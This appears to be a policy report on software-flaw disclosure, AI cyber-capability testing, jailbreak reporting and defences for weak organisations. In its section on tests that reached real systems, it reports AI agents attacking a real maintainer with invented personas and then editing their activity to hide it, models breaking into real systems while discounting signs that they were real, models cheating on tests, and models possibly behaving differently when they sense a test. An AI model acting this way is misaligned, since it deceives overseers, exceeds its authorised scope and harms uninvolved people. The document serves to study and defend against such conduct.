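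The number of flaws a thief could steal from a clearinghouse depends on how long it keeps each one. A clearinghouse that accepts 50 flaws a day and keeps each for 90 days holds 4,500 at any time. If it kept each for two weeks, it would hold 700. It could also keep only what it needs to recognise a duplicate, such as the program and the faulty function, and leave the exploit with the finder. This offers less protection than it would have a few years ago, because a thief with a capable AI model can now often work out an exploit from the flaw's location.

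Many of these flaws are already in other databases, including Anthropic's, which holds thousands that its reviewers have not yet examined. Gold Eagle adds another target for attackers, perhaps the most attractive one, because it collects flaws from many finders and identifies the most dangerous.

### Flaws that governments keep

The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for flaws that nobody else knows about. Keeping those flaws secret is risky because they can leak. The agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of the NHS trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations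 had not installed it.

American agencies have rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board. The board's members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments with more interest in defence, including the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the affected product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for spying. The presumption is that the government will tell the developer. Britain's GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, published a similar process in 2018.

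These rules answer part of the objection, because they would apply to flaws the NSA finds with a frontier model, so the agency is not free to keep whatever it likes. But the board works in secret, and the NSA provides its secretariat. In their first public count, American intelligence officials reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept. The charter also lets agreements with private partners restrict disclosure. Since developers would grant early access to models under nondisclosure terms, those terms should explicitly exclude flaws in other companies' software.

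AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a secret stock of zero-days each year. At that rate, about three quarters would still be secret after five years. If AI models raised the rate to 50% a year, only about 3% would remain secret after five years, and an agency would be leaving its own country's hospitals exposed for an advantage that ends much sooner. The agency could instead respond by exploiting each flaw faster, before it is disclosed.

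When a company submits a flaw to Gold Eagle, the NSA could use it against a foreign target in the weeks before a patch exists. It could hardly suppress the flaw, because the finder already knows about it. CERT/CC's normal practice of publishing after 45 days, with or without a patch, limits how long the NSA could exploit a flaw. A published rule that no agency may use a submitted flaw for attack would be better. Intelligence agencies would lose little under it, because a flaw that others know about and will soon fix is a poor basis for a long operation.

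Foreign developers have more reason to be wary, since the flaws may be in software that their own governments use. If American officials object to China's rule that companies report flaws to a ministry within two days, they can hardly expect a maintainer in Sweden to trust a clearinghouse that consults the NSA. Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, which is an important difference, but an American company could still submit a flaw in the Swedish maintainer's code without asking her. Foreign developers would have more reason to trust Gold Eagle if it told the developer of every affected program, in any country, as soon as it confirmed a flaw.

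### The public databases

Once a flaw is public, the CVE programme gives it a number, and the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds a severity score and a list of affected products. Both are American, but security teams around the world depend on them.

| Institution | Run by | Flaws it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | US Treasury, with CISA and others | Mostly unpublished |
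| CVE programme | MITRE, a nonprofit, with funding from CISA | Published; assigns the numbers |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | Published; adds severity and affected products |
| European Vulnerability Database | ENISA | Published; combines records from several sources |

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. Foreign governments complained, and CISA later promised them better representation. A CSO Online article from March 2026, reposted on longform.social, reported that the programme still had funding. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes the programme's current problem, which is that AI tools are flooding it with new flaws and drastically lowering the quality of its data.

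NIST had fallen behind even earlier, in February 2024. Since April 2026 it has added details only to the records it considers most important, such as those for flaws attackers are known to be exploiting and for software the federal government uses. This is sensible triage for the United States, but if a Portuguese hospital uses software that no American agency uses, flaws in that software may get CVE numbers and few other details.

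ENISA launched the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as the NIS2 directive required. It gives flaws its own identifiers alongside their CVE numbers, so Europe could keep records if the American CVE programme failed. For now, it draws heavily on CVE data. The EU leaves national response teams, one in each country, to coordinate the handling of most unpublished flaws. This avoids a single store for thieves to target, but makes it easier for two teams to work on the same flaw without noticing.

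A clearinghouse depends on these databases to make its ranking useful. Many organisations use automatic scanners that compare the software on their machines with the databases' lists of affected products. If Gold Eagle marks the compression flaw as urgent but the public record doesn't list the X-ray viewer that contains the library, the hospital's scanner will not flag the viewer.

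## What do independent red teams find, and what do they need?

A clearinghouse can act only on weaknesses that somebody has found. The people who built a system are often poor judges of it, because they know how it is supposed to work and a bad result embarrasses them. Independent red teams avoid both problems, but the term covers people who do quite different work.

### Three kinds of test

| What the testers attack | Question | Who does it |
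|---|---|---|
| A simulated network or a sample program, using a model with its misuse filters off | What could the model do for an attacker? | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), private evaluators |
| The model's safeguards | Can a user get the model to help with harmful work? | AISI, nonprofits such as FAR.AI, independent researchers |
| A real organisation's network | Would its staff and systems stop an intruder? | CISA, specialist security firms |

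A capability test might show that a model can take over a network like a hospital's. A safeguard test would show whether a criminal with an ordinary account could get that help, and a network test would show whether the hospital would notice the intrusion. The risk can therefore be modest even when the capability result is alarming, provided that attackers have to get past the safeguards and somebody is watching the network.

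### The 32-step network

AISI began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It later moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or measuring attacks. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute switched because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

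"The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, simulates a small company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

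Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

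### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that blocks malicious programs. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weak route planted by its designers.

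Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI's only instruction was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research network's chief administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

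| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

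The costs also bear on Marcus Hutchins's argument that AI takeovers were too expensive for criminals. His range of $8,000 to $42,000 per takeover matches the cost of about 333 million tokens at Mythos Preview's list prices. A success would take that many tokens if each attempt used 100 million, the limit AISI set for The Last Ones, and 30% of attempts succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 73 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, compared with at least $25 per million for Mythos. The cost per takeover therefore fell by a factor of about 50 from the bottom of Hutchins's range, and cheaper tokens account for more of the fall than better performance does. The real fall was probably smaller, because developers usually charge much less for text that a model rereads, and Hutchins may not have allowed for this.

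Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But the runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because any mistake in the range affects every run. In Zero Energy, a router mistake let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the results as if the attacker had started with a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test attackers outside the network and attackers with a foothold separately.

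Other features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches released since September. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring for attacks. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to respond, but the test can't show whether the models would have set off an alarm or could have been quieter if necessary.

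Zero Energy lacks the cloud services, ordinary users and forgotten old machines of a real company. This could make it harder to attack than a real company, because there are fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search. AISI has no human results on the range to compare with the models', and it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

### Scores as lower limits

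CAISI, part of NIST, uses a narrower test called ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals that a model achieves with the exploits it writes. Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Mosk reports that CAISI gave two other American models lower scores, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test makes it easy to compare models, but it doesn't measure how well they choose a target, move through a network or recover from mistakes.

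ExploitBench also stopped being difficult within months. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public version, which may differ from the one CAISI used. If the best models all score 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them.

Private evaluators still have harder tasks. The FrontierCyber test, from the security company Irregular, gives models goals to achieve on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%), so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

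*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a successful test establishes a lower limit on a model's abilities. A failed test proves much less, since a model might succeed under different conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or better instructions. The consulting firm Booz Allen showed how much such choices matter when it tested whether 18 American and Chinese models could break into a corporate network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos finished without supporting software, but that the ranking no longer held once the models had the help of a cheap program, which an attacker would also use.

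A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so evaluators have to read what a model did before they credit it with that skill.

### Tests that reached real systems

Giving a model a hard goal, hacking tools and an internet connection is dangerous in itself. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed one of its test systems sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

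The institute ran the same challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. One of those runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The nine runs were about a fifth of the 43 Mythos runs, but that fraction is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. This is because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

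AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents behaved this way even in some runs with correct instructions.

In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often wrote that they were being tested, so they may behave differently when they do not detect signs of a test.

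*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents with a different cause. Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

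Testers need different precautions against these two failures. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions said the test system was isolated, but it was not, so testers should check from inside it that it cannot reach the internet. AISI needed to allow some connections and block the rest. It now plans to make testers justify internet access each time, limit which connections an agent can make, and confirm that each task has a solution within the rules. Local copies of common hacking tools would remove much of the need for a connection.

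AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July. Its general security monitoring caught them only because one used Tor. AISI is therefore adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

These precautions make tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look anything up or download a missing tool, as a real attacker could. This is another reason to treat the result as a lower limit. The trade-off is still reasonable, because in July AISI's agents targeted people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

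### Reporting a safeguard failure

A "jailbreak" is a request or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. Raconteur reports that AISI tested 22 models with 1.8 million jailbreak attempts. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about 3.4%, and every model failed some of the time. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

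Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, think outsiders have no good way to tell them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

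OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their findings by criteria they cannot see. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers need its consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic also runs a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that anyone can join without signing an agreement. Participants can report the same technique to other developers, but Anthropic does not pay them.

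Some secrecy is clearly right, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Limits on telling other developers are much harder to defend. A universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the stricter agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may warn the others. If the researcher stays silent, the other companies' users remain exposed, and the only benefit is to the first company's reputation.

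Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay
- publish the criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year round and for every serious kind of harm
- share jailbreaks and fixes with one another routinely.

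Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Developers would jointly fund the rewards. The two are testers themselves and would benefit from better terms for testers, but their proposal follows a system that has worked for software flaws since 1988.

A neutral grader would correct both understated and overstated claims about a jailbreak's severity. Developers have a reason to play down a jailbreak, especially since an alleged one led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Finders have a reason to exaggerate, and even an automated finder with no reward at stake can do so, as curl's maintainers discovered. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners,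 which a future clearinghouse could use as a starting point.

Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that affect disclosure rules. When a developer improves the filters on a model it hosts, every user gets the change immediately, so users don't need the usual 45 days to install a patch. But nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Fixes for jailbreaks are also rarely as exact as software patches. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. A filter that blocks a whole class may also refuse more legitimate requests, including requests from defenders.

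In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released a first version of this system, FLARE-AI. The open-source tool sends third parties' reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that also handles reports for Gold Eagle. Using an established coordinator avoids the need to build a new one, but it adds to the work of analysts who, according to Katie Moussouris, already lacked the money for Gold Eagle.

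### Legal protection for researchers

Testers also need to know that their work is legal. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, whatever the motive. A researcher who checks without permission whether a hospital's login page has a known flaw may therefore commit an offence, even if she takes nothing and reports the flaw the same day. Criminals ignore the law, so here it mainly discourages the people who would have warned the hospital.

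In December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. In the United States, the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. This policy protects researchers less than a statute would, because a later administration can withdraw it and companies can still sue.

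A legal defence would have to set limits that a court can apply, such as requiring the researcher to look no further than necessary, keep no personal data and report promptly. AI agents complicate this because a researcher might tell an agent only to check for a flaw and find that the agent has gone on to exploit it. The law would need to specify how closely researchers must supervise their agents, or it could excuse carelessness.

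For researchers who test jailbreaks, the immediate risk is usually breach of contract. Most developers' terms of use prohibit trying to produce harmful output, and a researcher who does so can lose the account her work depends on. Developers could remove this risk without a change in the law by promising not to suspend or sue people who follow published rules.

### Access, time and pay

Legal protection lets outsiders test what the public can use. But they need the developer's cooperation to measure a model's full abilities, because only the developer can switch off the model's filters or provide it before release. Country News reports that AISI gets access under voluntary agreements. A developer that disliked the results could end such an agreement, so even a publicly funded tester has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

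Testers also need enough time, because short deadlines bias capability tests towards reassuring results. The test ran from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Four days were enough for a model that usually succeeded in 15 hours, but a slower one could have run out of time and looked safer than it was. AISI could run many copies at once, which allows more attempts but doesn't shorten a single long attack.

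The tester must also be free to publish even inconvenient results. AISI published its Zero Energy findings with a long list of their limitations, and it disclosed its own mistakes in the July incident. It said it would ask METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, to review that incident. But a government can have its own reasons for secrecy, as with the NSA's classified benchmark.

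A firm that helps to design a test of a product it also helps to sell has a conflict of interest, which can influence the test even when nobody intends it to. Evaluators should disclose such ties alongside their results. For example, on 5 November, days before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer Daybreak Red to its customers. Nothing suggests that this affected Zero Energy. AISI ran the tests, and whether a model recovers the administrator's password hash leaves little room for judgement.

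The problem is greater when the developer hires the tester directly, because a tester who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Public funding avoids this, and so would a common fund that developers pay into but do not control. The developer can also pay the tester directly if someone else approves the test plan and receives the results, which is roughly how supervisors test banks.

### Testing live networks

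A test of a real network can measure whether anyone notices an attack, which Zero Energy did not measure. NCSC's *Adversary simulation* describes such a test as measuring an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to an attack. In the United States, CISA may test federal agencies without permission or advance notice.

CISA (2024) describes its red team's 2023 test of a large agency. The team took over one part of the network but could not get from there into the Windows part because it lacked the login details. In a parallel effort, it got into the Windows network through phishing, found unprotected administrator passwords and took control of everything. It then used the agency's trusted connections to enter another organisation. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during this first phase of the test.

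CISA's red teams attacked two critical infrastructure organisations and gained control of the whole Windows domain in both. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A list of unpatched flaws would not have revealed that difference.

Banks have the most developed system for such tests. The Bank of England started a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required important financial institutions to undergo "threat-led" testing, normally at least every three years. A test has four main stages:

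1. The bank identifies the services it could least afford to lose, such as payments, and the supervisor approves the scope.
2. Specialists study which criminals or states would attack this bank, and write realistic scenarios.
3. Testers carry out the scenarios on the live systems for about three months. Only a small control group inside the bank knows, and it can stop the test if something goes wrong.
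4. The testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank gives the supervisor a plan for fixing what they found.

The bank pays for the test, but it cannot narrow the scope without approval or hide the result from its supervisor. EU rules require the largest banks to use outside testers. The full findings stay confidential, which protects the bank while it makes repairs but also prevents customers from learning how well their bank did. Keeping the test secret within the bank matters too, because staff who know it is coming will watch their screens more closely than usual.

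Britain is extending the idea beyond finance. In November 2026 the NCSC launched a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, under which it approves companies to test critical organisations. According to Whitehouse, the scheme is also meant to support the bodies that oversee those organisations. Approved testers are useful to a hospital only if it can afford them and has staff to act on the findings. A hospital whose machines are years behind on patches would learn more from a cheap scan than from testers imitating a foreign intelligence service for three months.

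Testing every three years is also too slow for AI-enabled attacks. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended simulated network to reliably taking over a hardened one. Banks could run shorter tests with AI agents between the full ones. Judging by Zero Energy, the computing would cost a few hundred dollars. Banks would first need to be sure the agents could not leave the agreed systems, since a bank's live systems connect to thousands of other companies that have not agreed to a test.

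## How can weak organisations and old software be protected?

A red team's findings help only an organisation that can act on them, and many hospitals, schools and small firms cannot. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Companies like Google already search their own code with AI and can adopt new defences quickly. Murphy and Stone argue that AI could leave trailing-edge organisations much less safe even if it helps well-funded defenders more than attackers.

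Large companies can lag behind on security too. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax lost records on about 148 million Americans through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Equifax had received a warning and patched its systems within days, but it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers broke in two months later, and the company took another 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, but Equifax had not followed through on either.

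### Why weak organisations could lose ground

The argument has four premises:

- Skilled attackers are scarcer than vulnerable targets, so many weak organisations are safe only because nobody has got round to them.
- AI makes attacks cheaper, lets less skilled people carry them out and makes the culprits harder to identify.
- AI shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and a working exploit.
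- Better defences reach weak organisations late, because each one has to fit new tools into its own mix of systems and there are too few specialists to help.

Simple economics connects the first two. If an attack costs C and succeeds with probability p, the smallest payment that makes it worthwhile is:

C / p

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and works one time in twenty. To break even, the attacker needs victims who can pay $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attacker needs victims who can pay only $4,000, which most dental practices can. These figures are invented, and real costs would fall less because criminals still have to negotiate with victims and launder the money.

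Events since August 2025 mostly support the first two premises. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which came from people using cheap tools against familiar weaknesses. The agency gave no count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

The prediction about identifying culprits has weaker support. The FBI took only weeks to blame North Korea for the theft from Binance in late October 2026, and the Artex framework leaves recognisable traces. But thousands of people may have copied Artex, so its traces identify the tool but not its user.

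One of the two researchers had used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours. Attackers as a whole have moved more slowly. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation has fallen, but it was still more than two months in the first half of 2026.

There is strong evidence that many organisations are slow to adopt defences. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

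One supporting claim, that writing fixes was not the main delay, is now out of date. It was reasonable in 2025, because software makers met the deadline for fixing nearly all the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported to them. Open-source maintainers have since fallen far behind in fixing the flaws that AI models report. Weak organisations now wait longer for some patches, and still take as long as before to install them.

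Weak organisations benefit when a supplier makes its products safer, as Murphy and Stone accept. A school that uses Google's email benefits from Google's security team without employing security staff of its own. This suggests judging each protection by how much work it requires from the organisation it protects.

### Exposing less and patching faster

An attacker on the internet can't directly attack a service that isn't reachable from the internet. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardened test network. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects open-weight models to reach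 similar ability during 2027.

The agency wants organisations to start with systems that face the internet. They should disconnect any that do not need to be online and move much of the rest behind a login system or a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved users. They should patch what remains exposed "within hours (rather than days)". If an exposed system is too old to scan, patch or monitor, they should plan to remove it and, until then, assume that someone may already have broken in. New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* singles out administrators' login pages, old systems and the technology that controls physical equipment.

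The benefits of exposing fewer services and patching them faster multiply. If a hospital has 20 exposed services, and each has two serious flaws a year that take 30 days to patch, the services spend a combined 1,200 days a year open to attack through known flaws. With five services and a two-day patching delay, the total falls to 20 days, a sixtieth as much.

Disconnecting a forgotten service is easy. Most of the work is finding it and checking that nobody depends on it. An AI model can help by reading network traffic and system logs to list machines that the staff have forgotten. Murphy and Stone think this would probably have revealed the application that Equifax missed.

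Some services have to stay public, such as the page where patients book appointments. A VPN is also reachable from the internet, so a flaw in it can expose everything behind it. None of this would have stopped the attack on Ireland's health service, which began with an emailed spreadsheet.

Patching within hours leaves little time for testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals. A sensible compromise is to update exposed systems automatically and let machines that support patient treatment wait until the update has run safely elsewhere. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes earlier NCSC advice that follows a similar order, starting at the edge of the network and moving inwards.

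Many machines will never get a patch. "We can't patch everything," the NCSC's Paul Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale* reports that the agency wants organisations to replace unsupported systems. A hospital can't readily replace a working scanner that cost a million pounds, but it can put the scanner on its own section of the network and let it communicate only with the server that stores its images.

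### Services that protect many organisations at once

Protective domain-name filtering requires almost no effort from its users. Before a computer can open a website, it requests the numerical address behind the site's name from a domain-name server. A protective server first checks the name against a list of malicious ones and does not return the address if it finds a match. This can keep an employee away from a fake login page and cut off malware that needs instructions from its operator.

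An organisation usually switches on the filter by changing a network setting. One report of a malicious site can then protect every user of the service. In 2019 the Global Cyber Alliance, a nonprofit, estimated that such filters could prevent about a third of data breaches. The alliance helped found Quad9, a free filtering service, so it had an interest in a high figure.

The filter can't block a malicious name until someone has identified it, and AI makes it cheaper to build a new fake site for every victim. Malware can avoid the filter by connecting directly to a numerical address. The filter also doesn't stop an AI agent that attacks an exposed server from outside.

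Managed detection covers some of that gap. A security company monitors many customers' machines day and night, investigates alerts and, with permission, disconnects a machine that an intruder controls. Few small organisations could do this alone, because keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees. At $80,000 each, they cost $400,000 a year. If a hundred small customers can share this team, each pays about $4,000 a year plus a share of the provider's other costs.

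The provider may also recognise an intruder it has already seen at another customer. A provider with authority to disconnect servers might have stopped the attack on Ireland's health service, where nobody acted properly on the antivirus alerts. Without that authority, it could only have sent another email to staff who had already overlooked others. A hospital also has to tell the provider in advance which machines the provider must never disconnect without calling a doctor.

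When a shared provider fails, many of its customers can also be harmed at once. In July 2021 criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software, which IT companies used to look after their customers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. Small firms should usually pay specialists, as those businesses had, and a shared service can still be much safer than what a small firm would manage alone. But its provider needs the scrutiny that a bank gets, including independent red teams.

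Britain's planned Cyber Shield would extend shared protection to the whole country. Futurescot describes "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect intruders, contain them and fix problems. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would share findings across organisations. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology list six capabilities the system needs, some of which still require research.

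Weak organisations could benefit soonest from the parts of the plan that operate from outside their own systems. These include scanning important British networks and websites for exposed systems, and blocking malicious domains nationally. A school would benefit from the blocking without doing anything, but it would need a quick way to appeal, because a mistaken entry on a national list could make a legitimate website unreachable across the country.

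Agents that change live systems are much further off, since nobody yet knows how to make their actions safe enough. Trailing-edge networks may be the hardest place to use them. Before restarting a server, an agent in a well-run company can look up which services depend on it, but in a neglected hospital the only person who knows may be an engineer who has retired.

### Shields that block an exploit before the patch

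A temporary shield leaves the flaw in place but blocks something the exploit needs. OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool for this, on 23 November 2026. Zorz (2026) explains in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* that switching off a risky operation can take a service offline, because legitimate requests may use the same operation. A shield is meant to distinguish those requests from attacks.

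Shirudo relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs at set points inside the kernel without restarting the machine. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) and Bisi (2026), in *Shirudo*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. An AI agent finds a flaw, or reads about one, and reproduces the exploit.
2. The agent writes a small program that recognises the exploit's behaviour and blocks it.
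3. The security team runs the program in observation mode, to see whether it would also block legitimate requests.
4. An operator approves and cryptographically signs the shield.
5. Each machine fetches the shield, checks the signature and loads it. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a record that the operator can check later.
6. The team installs the real patch and removes the shield.

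In a test, OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield for Java4Shell, a flaw in Java. The shield checked the input to one of Java's standard decoding functions. It stopped an exploit aimed at the search program Elasticsearch, which kept running throughout. The tool's makers designed and ran the test, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

Better evidence comes from a talk by Shirudo's developers. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in *shirudo*, had an AI model write detectors for 489 serious Linux flaws from June to September 2026. A detector only reports the exploit, and a shield has to stop it. The results were:

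| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working detector | 317 | 65% |
| Verified shield | 30 | 6% |

The developers do not yet know how many of the other detectors they can turn into shields. Often a program cannot safely stop an exploit at the point where it can detect it. Their example is CopyFail, a Linux flaw from May 2026. A program can observe the exploit deep in the kernel, but to block it, the shield has to stop programs from opening a socket, a standard communication channel. Legitimate programs may need that channel, so a person has to decide whether the protection is worth the disruption.

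A working shield can save a lot of time. Fastabend and colleagues cite the internet company Cloudflare, which updates and restarts its machines on a four-week cycle but used the same kernel feature to protect its whole fleet from CopyFail in 26 to 30 hours. The developers consider even that too slow and want shields in place within hours.

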